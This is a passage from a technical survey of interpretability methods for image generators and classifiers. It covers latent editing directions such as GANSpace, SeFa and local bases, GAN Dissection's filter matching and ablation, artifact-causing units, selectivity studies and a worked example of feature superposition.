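The evaluation of GANSpace relies on example images. Compared with edits from methods that use labels, some of its edits looked very similar and others were slightly more entangled. The researchers had searched for the matching edits by hand.

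Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found GANSpace's edits highly entangled and replaced PCA with independent component analysis (ICA). They judged by eye that the resulting edits were more disentangled, and they found directions for weight, brightness and background that PCA had missed. They also applied random edits to 1,000 StyleGAN2 images. The FID between the original and edited sets was 25.26 for PCA, 25.48 for ICA with 20 components and 20.13 for ICA with 100. But leaving the images unchanged would give an FID of 0, so a lower value may only mean weaker edits. ICA also needs non-Gaussian sources, and the principal coordinates of W look almost Gaussian, which limits how well ICA can separate them.

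### Directions from the generator's weights

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, proposed SeFa, which needs neither labels nor samples. Most generators begin by applying a linear layer to the latent vector, y = Az + b. A step along n changes the output of this layer by

$$A(z + \alpha n) + b - (Az + b) = \alpha A n$$

This change is the same for every image. SeFa looks for the unit vector n that makes it as large as possible, which means maximising $\|An\|^2 = n^\top A^\top A\, n$ subject to $n^\top n = 1$. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

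$$2A^\top A\, n - 2\lambda n = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^\top A\, n = \lambda n$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, and for each of them $\|An\|^2 = \lambda$. To see that the one with the largest eigenvalue is the best choice, write any unit vector as a combination of perpendicular eigenvectors, $n = \sum_i c_i v_i$ with $\sum_i c_i^2 = 1$. Then

$$\|An\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2 \le \lambda_{\max}$$

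If the two eigenvalues are 9 and 1, for example, a unit step along the first eigenvector changes y by 3, and a unit step along the second changes it by 1. A unit step in the direction halfway between the two eigenvectors changes y by √5 ≈ 2.24.

Maximising the effect would give only one direction, so SeFa takes the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For StyleGAN, Shen and Zhou stack the matrices that turn w into style vectors, either for all layers or for a chosen group. The computation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace is PCA on latent codes.

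The derivation identifies the input directions that the first layer amplifies most, but it does not ensure that each direction matches a single concept. The later layers are not linear, and an eigenvector can mix age with glasses as easily as any other vector can. Shen and Zhou compared the method with InterFaceGAN on ProGAN by measuring how each edit changed three predicted scores.

| Direction labelled | InterFaceGAN: change in gender / age / glasses | SeFa: change in gender / age / glasses |
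|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.59 / 0.20 / 0.08 | 0.55 / 0.46 / 0.09 |
| Age | 0.35 / 0.50 / 0.08 | −0.25 / 0.34 / 0.10 |
| Glasses | 0.37 / 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.55 / 0.46 / 0.09 |

SeFa controls gender nearly as strongly as InterFaceGAN, but editing gender with it changes age more than twice as much. Its table rows for gender and glasses are identical, so it found no separate direction for glasses. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses don't satisfy the objective because they are not a large variation. A method that ranks directions by size will tend to miss small but important details, which is a serious limitation. But SeFa found directions for brightness and hair style, for which classifiers are hard to get.

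Shen and Zhou also asked ten annotators to judge the top 50 directions for each of three groups of layers in five StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 models. In the earliest layers, only 9 to 15 of the 50 had an obvious effect, and the annotators found nearly all of these meaningful. In the late layers of a model for street scenes, 36 appear to have had an obvious effect and 15 a clear meaning. (The caption gives the two numbers the other way round, but a direction seems unlikely to be meaningful without a visible effect.) Even when most directions have an obvious effect, a person may have to discard more than half of them.

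### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, train the directions themselves. The columns of a matrix A are K candidate directions. The program picks a column k and a step size ε at random and generates two images:

$$G(z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad G\big(z + A(\varepsilon e_k)\big)$$

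Here $e_k$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position k, so the product selects column k. A second network, the reconstructor, receives both images and predicts k and ε. The generator stays fixed while A and the reconstructor train together to make these predictions accurate. The predictions can be accurate if each direction has a recognisable effect that is similar in every image. Predicting ε discourages directions that turn every face into the same picture, because the reconstructor could easily identify such a direction but couldn't predict the size of the step from the result.

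*Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) uses the method because it doesn't need perpendicular directions. This helps with correlated attributes, whose separate edits are not perpendicular in the linear model. By contrast, GANSpace's components in W and SeFa's eigenvectors are always perpendicular.

The medical study also describes a score for such directions, the share of cases in which the reconstructor identifies the correct direction. But two directions, like InfoGAN's codes, can be easy to tell apart and still be entangled. For example, one might make faces older and add a smile, while the other makes them older and removes the smile.

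The output is again K unnamed directions. Zhou writes that naming the directions and evaluating the results remain open problems for all approaches without labels. He considers methods that use labels the best for editing wherever labels or classifiers exist.

### How far an edit can go

Every latent direction stops working if the code is moved far enough along it. In ProGAN's Z, fewer than one sample in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary. When Shen and colleagues went beyond that distance along the gender direction, the faces no longer looked like the same person. GANSpace's sliders for the first ten or so components work within about 2 standard deviations of the mean; beyond that, the image becomes unrealistic. The slider for face roundness, a much later component, works up to 20 standard deviations. Later components have smaller standard deviations, so a shift of the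 same number of standard deviations covers a shorter distance in W.

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied these limits for simple operations such as zooming, shifting and recolouring. A program can carry out these operations on a finished image, so no one has to supply labels. They looked for the direction n that best imitates the operation:

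$$\min_n\ \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\Big[\,\text{distance}\big(G(z + \alpha n),\ \text{edit}(G(z), \alpha)\big)\Big]$$

Edits along latent directions had a limited range, which appeared to be related to the variety of the training images. A generator trained on centred objects can move an object only somewhat off centre before the image stops looking realistic.

Härkönen and colleagues found no component that shifts a face sideways in StyleGAN2, because the training photographs are carefully aligned. But ProGAN can go somewhat beyond what is common in its training data. Shen and colleagues used it to produce many profile views and faces with glasses, although the training set contains few of either.

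Some edits also fail because the generator does not produce certain combinations of attributes. GANSpace's "wrinkles" edit ages adults but has no significant effect on children, and its lipstick edit works on female faces but does little to male ones. The edits for masculinity and age combine freely, except that the model does not produce a masculine child. Other attributes change together, apparently because of how people take photographs. Making a car sportier puts it on an open road, and turning a dog often opens its mouth. A direction can therefore work well for most faces and be useless for some, which an average score over random images may hide.

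### When the best direction depends on the image

A fixed direction for an attribute works well only if the same step has the same effect everywhere in the latent space. Suppose that age corresponds to the angle of a point around the origin of a plane, with larger angles giving older faces. At (1, 0), a small step in the direction (0, 1) increases the angle and makes the face older. At (0, 1), the same step only moves the point further from the origin, and the direction that changes age alone is (−1, 0). The direction for age therefore has to depend on the face being edited.

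SeFa has this problem too. A step along n adds the same αAn to the first layer's output for every image, but the effect on the picture also depends on the non-linear layers that follow.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, compute separate directions for each image. Let J(z) be the Jacobian of StyleGAN's mapping network at z, the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to z. A small step δ in Z moves w by about J(z)δ. Applying SeFa's mathematics to J(z) instead of A gives the steps δ that move w the most, and the corresponding movements J(z)δ are directions in W. Choi and colleagues call these directions the local basis, which depends on z because J does.

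They compared the spaces spanned by these directions at different points of StyleGAN2's W and found that W is warped, meaning that the local directions turn from place to place. They suggest this explains why fixed directions have had limited success. Edits along the local basis stayed realistic over longer distances. However, a name given to a direction at one face may not apply at another, where the directions may point elsewhere or come in a different order.

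Zhou describes two other methods that edit images without moving along a fixed straight line. StyleFlow replaces the linear edit with an invertible non-linear network, and edits faces more precisely. StyleCLIP takes a text description and searches for a new w whose image matches it, with penalties for moving too far from the original w and for changing the person's identity. The optimisation produces one edited image at a time, so it doesn't identify a reusable direction.

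### Using directions to train an encoder

Directions can also help train the encoder that the usual disentanglement scores need. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, find directions in the latent space of an ordinary generator with methods like those above, and generate images with known positions along these directions. They then train an encoder to predict the positions from the images. On test sets with known factors, their approach scored about as well as the best methods that build disentanglement into training, with few or no extra settings to tune.

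That is an advantage, since Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to choose such settings without labels. The result also suggests that ordinary GAN training arranges simple factors along recoverable directions, at least in rendered images. But the scores don't test how well the directions separate factors like age and glasses, which are correlated in the data.

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2022) proposed DisCo in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*. DisCo learns latent directions and an image encoder together. For each direction, it moves several latent vectors along it, generates the images before and after, and subtracts their encodings. Training makes these differences similar for steps along the same direction and dissimilar for different ones. As in Voynov and Babenko's method, the directions have to be distinguishable, but in DisCo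 different directions should also change separate components of the encoding. Ren and colleagues reported better disentanglement scores than earlier methods and applied DisCo to VAEs and normalizing flows as well as GANs.

### Directions in newer generators

Work on GANs still uses these methods. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey of GANs trained on small data sets, presents GANSpace as a way to get more control and more varied images. Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* that such methods don't transfer easily to diffusion or flow models, which build an image in many small steps.

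Turan and colleagues train an encoder that turns each intermediate image of a flow model into a list of numbers y, chosen so that a single matrix L describes the whole path from noise to image:

$$y_t = e^{tL}\, y_0$$

They then look for editing directions in this linear space and translate the edits back into images. This is close to the original hope for GANs, except that they train for the linear structure instead of relying on the generator to have it.

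The identifiability problem also arises here, in a milder form. Turan and colleagues prove that if y satisfies the equation, so does any invertible linear mixture of its coordinates, with a matching change to L. They argue that a decoder which turns y back into an image removes this ambiguity. But the decoder is trained together with the encoder, so its first layer could presumably undo the mixing, as in the rotation argument.

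## Filters that match objects and filters that cause them

Unlike a latent direction, a filter has a feature map. Researchers can compare this map with the objects in an image, and can change only one region of it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did both in *GAN Dissection*, using ProGANs trained on scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms.

Bau and colleagues cut the generator in two at a chosen layer. The first part turns z into a stack of feature maps, r, and the second part turns r into the image. The second part receives nothing else, so r must contain the information about every tree in the picture. They wanted to know how r encodes this information, and in particular whether a few filters control the trees while the rest of the layer has little effect on them.

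### Matching filters to objects

To test whether filter u matches an object class c, such as trees, they proceeded as follows.

1. Generate images and record the filter's feature map for each one.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image. In a ProGAN for 256×256 images, the maps in layer 4 have 8×8 cells, so one cell covers 32×32 pixels.
3. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold t. These form the mask $M_u$.
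4. Run a segmentation network, which assigns the pixels of an image to object classes, on the generated image. The pixels it assigns to class c form the mask $S_c$.
5. Compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u \cap S_c|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u \cup S_c|}$$

The threshold t maximises the ratio of the two masks' mutual information to their joint entropy on a separate set of images. If the filter's mask covers 10,000 pixels on average, tables cover 12,000, and the overlap is 5,500, the union is 16,500 pixels and the IoU is 0.33.

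Each filter gets the label of the class with the highest IoU. It counts as a match if the IoU is above 0.05 and the two masks agree on more than 75% of all pixels. When an object is large, a filter unrelated to it could pass this test. If the object covers a tenth of the image and the filter's mask covers a random tenth, they overlap on 1% of the pixels and together cover 19%. The IoU is then 0.053, and the masks agree on 82% of the pixels.

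Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, changed the rule so that the mask covers the 1% of pixels with the filter's highest values across all images, and the IoU has to exceed 0.04. An unrelated filter can't reach 0.01 under this rule. But no filter can pass for an object that covers a quarter of all pixels, because a mask that covers 1% of pixels gives an IoU of at most 0.04. The two studies use different rules, so their IoU values and counts are not comparable.

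In the 2018 study, one filter in a dining-room model matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the filter wasn't tied to one pattern of pixels. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 filters matched tables or parts of tables. In one layer of a living-room model, 65 of 512 filters matched sofas. Many filters matched parts of objects, such as the legs of kitchen stools, and a conference-room model had separate filters for people's heads and bodies.

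Filters that matched objects were mainly in the middle of the network. In the living-room model, only two filters in the first layer were clearly tied to an object class, and both were biased towards the ceiling. Many filters in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and parts, while those from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. This fits the order that Karras and colleagues found when they mixed styles in StyleGAN.

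Bau and colleagues also compared three versions of ProGAN. Giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of images increased the number of distinct concepts with a matching filter by more than 40%. Normalising the values at each position of the feature maps then increased the number of matching filters by 19%. Both changes made the images more realistic, so better generators may have more filters that match objects. But the segmentation network also works better on realistic images, which could account for part of the increase.

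### Whether the labels are right

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the images in which a filter was most active, with the active regions highlighted. Each of the 512 filters in layer 4 of a living-room model received five to nine descriptions of one or two words. For 201 filters, at least half of these descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

The automatic method gave 154 of these 201 filters a confident label. It chose the same word as the people for 104 of them, and most of the other labels were close, such as "curtain" where people wrote "window". In a second round, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 automatic labels, so the low threshold seldom led to a wrong name for a filter that people could name. The comparison excludes the other 311 filters (61% of the layer), which people did not name consistently. Some later methods train filters to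 represent one concept each instead of relying on such filters to appear.

The five rejected labels also point to a weakness in the human names, which are based on a filter's strongest responses and may not fit its usual behaviour. People called one filter a sofa filter after seeing its 20 strongest images, but across 1,000 images it was active mostly on ceilings.

For 47 of the 201 filters, people agreed on a name but the method had no confident label. In some cases this was because the segmentation network lacked the concept, such as the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, on which one filter was active. In the 2018 study, the network's vocabulary was 336 object classes, 29 parts and 25 materials, to which the researchers added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object. The method can't find anything outside this list. It also can't find properties such as age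 and head pose, which have no region of their own that a mask could outline, as it can with glasses.

The segmentation network also makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues report in the 2020 study that its mean IoU was only 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts, so a poor match may reflect an error by the network rather than a problem with the filter. In distorted bedrooms from an older GAN, it labeled regions as "sky", "ground" and "building". Ignoring the filters most active on unrealistic images removed many of these false labels. The same network measures how much of an object remains after an intervention, so its errors also affect the causal tests.

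### Finding the filters that cause an object

A filter can match an object without causing it. For example, a filter that helps draw curtains may match windows fairly well because its high values often fall on or near them, but setting it to zero would remove only the curtains. Objects may also depend on several filters together. Bau and colleagues therefore intervened on sets of filters. They ablated a set by forcing its values to zero, and inserted it by forcing its values to a constant vector k, which holds each filter's average activation where the generator draws the object. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

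The average causal effect of a set U on a class c is the difference between the two resulting images:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(\text{image with } U \text{ inserted})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(\text{image with } U \text{ ablated})\big]$$

Here $s_c$ is the segmentation for class c divided by the class's average share of the image, which makes rare and common objects comparable. If trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, 35% after insertion and 8% after ablation, the effect is (0.35 − 0.08)/0.20 = 1.35. A set of filters can score well if inserting it adds many trees, even if ablating it removes few, so the two parts are worth looking at separately.

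A layer with 512 filters has more than 10³⁵ different sets of 20, which rules out trying them all. Bau and colleagues instead give every filter a number $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the intervention affects it:

$$\text{partial ablation: } (1-\alpha_u)\, r_u \qquad\qquad \text{partial insertion: } \alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u)\, r_u$$

With α = 0 the filter keeps its normal values, and with α = 1 it takes the forced ones. Gradient descent then looks for

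$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \|\alpha\|_2\big)$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect and the second penalises the use of many filters. The search starts from the IoU values, scaled so that the best match has α = 1. Most locations are uninformative for rare objects, so the researchers choose training locations where half already contain the object and the other half would contain it if every filter took its value in k. After the search, they keep only the 20 filters with the largest α and use the same set for every image.

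### Removing objects

In the conference-room model, ablating a set of 20 of the 512 filters removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were harder to remove from other kinds of room, and in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables were in conference rooms. In some scenes, ablation replaced windows with similar-looking objects such as paintings.

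Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires it, as a conference room requires chairs. The number of filters may also matter. The dining-room model had 31 filters for tables in one layer, so if the conference-room model has a similar number, removing 20 would leave some table filters working. Both explanations fit the results, and tests that remove at most 20 filters can't distinguish between them.

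In the 2020 study, ablating the 20 filters with the highest IoU for trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 church images and left the buildings unchanged. A high IoU was therefore a good guide to which filters matter, although nearly half the tree pixels remained. In a test on kitchens, a threshold on the best-known window filter predicted whether an image had a large window with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the generator also drew large windows when this filter was inactive, so other filters must be able to produce them.

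Walls and windows appeared where trees disappeared. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator computes parts of the building that the finished image hides. Later layers may also be filling the gap with whatever suits the surroundings, and there is no true hidden wall to compare the result with.

### Inserting doors

To add a door, the researchers set 20 door filters in layer 4 of the church model to high values at a single position. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, and its size, orientation and material suited the wall. The edit worked especially well on top of a window, and on top of an existing door it made that door larger. The same values produced almost no door pixels in the sky or on a tree. The 2020 study repeated the test at every position in 10,000 images, with filters chosen by IoU, and found the same pattern.

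The filters had identical values in all these places, so the difference must come from the rest of the network. In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues traced the change through the later layers. The change grew until layer 12, relative to the normal size of the values in each layer, and was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppress a door in the sky. A filter's effect therefore depends on the image, as the effect of a latent direction does. Someone who tested the door filters only in the sky would wrongly conclude that they have nothing to do with doors.

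The researchers also built a painting program on these interventions. A user chooses a concept such as "dome" and brushes it onto a generated picture. The program then forces the concept's 20 filters on there. Erasing the concept sets those filters to zero. The generator determines the details of the edit, for example by replacing a steeple with the new dome.

### Filters that produce artifacts

Some filters are active mainly where an image looks wrong. In the 2018 study, people looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each filter in layer 4 and picked out 20 filters whose images had visible defects, which took about ten minutes. The researchers then generated 10,000 images in which these filters were highly active, ablated the filters and computed the FID against 50,000 real photographs.

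- The unchanged images had an FID of 43.16.
- Ablating the 20 chosen filters lowered it to 27.14.
- Ablating 20 random filters gave 43.17.

People found the repaired image more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for random filters. *On the Units of GANs*, another account of the same work, gives different figures for this test, with FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11 and people preferring the repaired image 79.0% of the time. The effect is large in both versions. But the images were selected because the faulty filters were active in them, so the FID of the model's ordinary output would improve less.

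Bau and colleagues also tried to find the faulty filters automatically. For each filter, they computed the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Half of the 20 filters with the worst scores were among the 20 that people had picked. *GAN Dissection* reports that ablating the 20 worst-scoring filters lowered the FID to 27.6, almost as far as ablating the hand-picked ones did.

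This automatic method was less reliable on other models. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) labelled 1,000 defective images from each of three ProGANs and compared several ways of repairing them. The paper's own method trains a classifier to recognise defective images, uses it to mark the defective region, and picks the filters whose masks have the highest IoU with that region. A second version weakens such filters in several successive layers instead of setting them to zero in one. The table gives the FID of each set of images.

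| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random filters ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Filters with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Filters that match the defective region ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Matching filters weakened in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

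Choosing filters by FID helped on churches and bedrooms, but on faces it did more harm than choosing them at random. One reason is that a bad FID doesn't always mean a defect. In the church model, the filter with the fifth-worst score was active on images that looked natural and may have shown an unusual kind of church. The FID of the images that activate a filter most strongly also reflects how varied those images are.

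A single artifact, like a single object, depended on several filters. Ablating either automatically chosen set of 20 filters left a certain texture error in the church images, but ablating 15 filters that Tousi and colleagues picked by hand removed it. In another picture, ablating more filters gradually removed a stain but also spoiled the trees and the church. In face images, a repair meant for the background sometimes removed a person's glasses, so even filters chosen for their overlap with a defect can have other effects. After the best repair, human raters considered only about half of the images normal. On StyleGAN2, an adapted version of the method lowered the FID of 100 defective faces only from 117.91 to 113.08.

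Two other studies look for the sources of artifacts without labels or a classifier. Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) observe in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* that some parts of a feature map are active only in a small region around one latent vector. Ablating the filters with the most activity of this kind improved a realism score in five of seven models, though only slightly in some, and lowered it for the ProGANs trained on churches and bedrooms.

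*Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* (Choi, Chang and Choi, 2022) studies single positions in feature maps, which are smaller units than filters. The method sets a position to zero if it is active in at most 30% of generated images. Doing this in three early layers of StyleGAN2 lowered the FID of 1,300 defective faces from 48.9 to 29.6. Adding a fourth layer raised the FID to 39.2, and zeroing random active positions in the original three layers gave 178.0. Faces with the most rarely active positions were less realistic than those with the fewest, but much more varied. Zeroing these positions therefore tends to remove unusual features along with the defects, and the images lose detail if the cut-off is too high.

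### Filters in audio GANs

The matching step needs a segmentation of the output, which is easy to get for images but harder for sound. Beguš and Zhou (2022), in *Interpreting Intermediate Convolutional Layers of Generative CNNs Trained on Waveforms*, studied WaveGAN, which turns 100 random numbers into about one second of audio. Its feature maps run along time instead of across an image. The training data were short pieces of English speech with a p, t or k followed by a vowel, some with an s in front.

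Beguš and Zhou found single feature maps "highly sporadic", meaning that the same map could represent different properties in similar outputs. The average of all the maps in a layer was much easier to interpret. In the layer before the output, vowel length in this average predicted vowel length in the finished sound with an R² of 0.97 over 25 examples. The average also correlated with loudness (0.62) and pitch (0.53). These properties are therefore present in the layer as a whole, but this doesn't show that any one filter is responsible for them.

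The filters were somewhat specialised. One latent coordinate largely controls whether the output contains an s, and the researchers pushed it far beyond its training range to make 500 outputs intended to have an s and 500 intended to have none. They averaged each feature map over these outputs and sorted the maps into two clusters. The maps in one cluster were active almost only during the s, while those in the other were also active during the rest of the syllable. The researchers chose the number of clusters in advance, so a finer division may exist. They changed only latent variables, not the filters, so they did not test whether ablating the first cluster would remove the s.

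## What qualifies a part of the network as an interpretable unit

A filter can match the trees in generated images without causing them to appear. Whether it counts as an interpretable unit depends on which conditions one requires. Six are in use, and each has a counterexample. Suppose we want to find the part of a face generator that controls glasses.

1. It matches the concept. A filter could have high values exactly where the glasses are, while every weight leading out of it is zero. Removing it would change nothing.
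2. It causes the concept. An early filter that helps draw the whole head meets this condition, because a picture without a head has no glasses.
3. It affects nothing else. This is modularity, and a filter that draws only the left lens has it. Taken literally, the condition is also too strict, since removing glasses has to restore the eyebrows behind them.
4. No other part carries the concept. This is compactness. If a separate filter draws sunglasses, the filter for ordinary glasses fails, though a person could still use it to add glasses to any face.
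5. It behaves alike across images. The door filters in *GAN Dissection* drew doors on walls and almost none in the sky, which is a sensible difference.
6. People agree on its name. People can agree and be wrong, as they were about the "sofa" filter that was mostly active on ceilings.

Duplicates also make the causal test unreliable. If either of two filters is enough to draw glasses, ablating one has no effect.

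### What people can say about a filter

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared human and automatic labels for the filters of AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, trained here to recognise kinds of places. In an earlier study, people had described the image patches that activated each filter most. New raters confirmed a description for 57 of the 96 filters in the first convolutional layer and 194 of the 256 in the fifth. For these filters, a second group of raters accepted the human descriptions 82% of the time in the first layer and 91% in the fifth, compared with 37% and 71% for the labels from automatic matching.

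The raters judged only the patches that activated a filter most. Someone who understands a filter should also be able to predict which of two new images will activate it more, but agreement on a name doesn't test that. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, give a reason to expect mistakes in such predictions. They took the classifier filter that best matched a concept, such as "dog" or "train", and examined every image that contained the object. In many of these images, the filter's mask did not overlap the object at all, often because no activation exceeded the threshold. A person who had seen only the strongest patches would expect the filter to respond to the object in those images.

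### Rotating a layer's filters

Even a filter that matches a concept well may be no more interpretable than a random mixture of filters. In a layer with 256 filters, each location has 256 activations, and any weighted sum of these also produces a map. Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that concepts lie along most directions in this 256-dimensional space, so single filters have no advantage over random mixtures. The second is that training aligns concepts with individual filters. Earlier research had favoured the first.

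To decide between them, Bau and colleagues took the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, f(x), and multiplied its activations by a random rotation Q. Each of the 256 new maps is a mixture of all the old ones. The rest of the network, g, can undo the rotation:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^\top r), \qquad r = Q f(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g'(r) = g(f(x))$$

The rotated network gives the same answer as the original for every image. The researchers compared the original and rotated maps with 1,197 labelled concepts. They marked the top 0.5% of each map's values and counted a match when the marked area overlapped a concept's labelled area with an IoU above 0.04. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. This contradicts the hypothesis that all directions are equally interpretable.

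*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the study, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a drop in both. It also suggests why earlier researchers saw no difference. For some concepts, such as heads, the image patches that most strongly activate a random mixture of units look consistent, but the IoU over the whole data set is lower.

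The alignment isn't necessary for accuracy. When the researchers retrained the top layers, the network classified 51.9% of images correctly with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of matched concepts, although accuracy was 50.5% with it and 50.0% without it. The alignment plausibly comes from the non-linear function that acts on each feature map separately.

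This experiment compares filters only with random directions. A random direction in 256 dimensions typically gives each filter a weight of about 1/16, so it mixes many filters and contains little of any one. A well-chosen direction could still match a concept better than any single filter.

The numbers also come from classifiers. The construction works in a generator too, but the batch normalisation result shows that the degree of alignment depends on how a network was trained. The GAN ablations in the previous section compared chosen filters with random filters, so they do not show how well a random mixture would do.

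### Combinations fitted to a concept

Fong and Vedaldi tested well-chosen directions. For each concept, they learned one weight per filter and predicted a mask from the weighted sum:

$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{1}\big[A_k(x) > T_k\big]\Big)$$

Here $A_k$ is the map of filter k, $T_k$ is its threshold, and the bracketed term is 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A single filter is the special case with only one nonzero weight.

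The learned combination of filters outlined the concept at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts in AlexNet's fifth layer and 91.6% in its first. When the task was to tell whether an image contains the concept, the combination did at least as well for about 88% of concepts in both layers. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training examples or very small objects.

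Fong and Vedaldi also varied the number of filters in the combination. Outlining worked best with 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Many filters served several concepts. One filter best matched the bodies of sheep, horses and cows, though "the torso of a farm animal" could reasonably count as one concept.

A combination of filters predictably does better than a single filter, since the fitting procedure used labels and could have chosen just one. The number of filters needed is more informative, though some may help only through context. When the task was to recognise whole images, the learned weights for "bedroom" were very similar to those for "headboard" (cosine 0.90). Such weights predict bedrooms well but don't show that the network has a separate representation of bedrooms.

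The two experiments are compatible, because filters match concepts much better than random directions do but usually worse than fitted directions. Fong and Vedaldi also found that for about 80% of concepts from the third layer onwards, filters that matched the concept well on their own tended to get larger weights.

### Selective filters and their importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a classifier depends more on filters that respond mainly to one class. They defined

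$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a filter's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. Averages of 3 and 1 give a selectivity of 0.5. They then ablated the filters and measured the damage. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this, and in later layers there was no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explanations based on selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features.

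Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing one filter can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the overall average. Removing a filter that responds to beds lowered AlexNet's accuracy over 365 kinds of place from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. A filter's selectivity predicted how much accuracy fell on the class most harmed by its removal. Removing the five most important filters for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, while removing random filters had a negligible effect.

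A causal test of a GAN unit has to measure the unit's effect on the concept it is thought to represent. Ablating a filter for a rare object may hardly affect a metric computed over all images, such as the FID, even if the object disappears completely.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective filters to learn its task. Experiments can test this by rewarding or penalising selectivity during training. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) summarises experiments of this kind by Leavitt and Morcos, in which reducing selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it, while increasing selectivity did significant harm. Timing may also matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating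 selective neurons did more damage early in training than later. These results all concern classifiers, and they suggest that a network can work well without filters that people find easy to interpret.

### Three features in two filters

A filter is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. One possible cause is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, illustrate it with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. Suppose a layer has two filters and uses these directions for smile, glasses and hat:

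$$w_{\text{smile}} = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_{\text{glasses}} = \left(\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_{\text{hat}} = (-1, 0)$$

The activations h are the sum of the directions for the features present. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero. The dot product of any two different directions is −½.

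| Features present | Activations h | Products for smile, glasses, hat | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | (0.5, 0.87) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Smile and glasses | (1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

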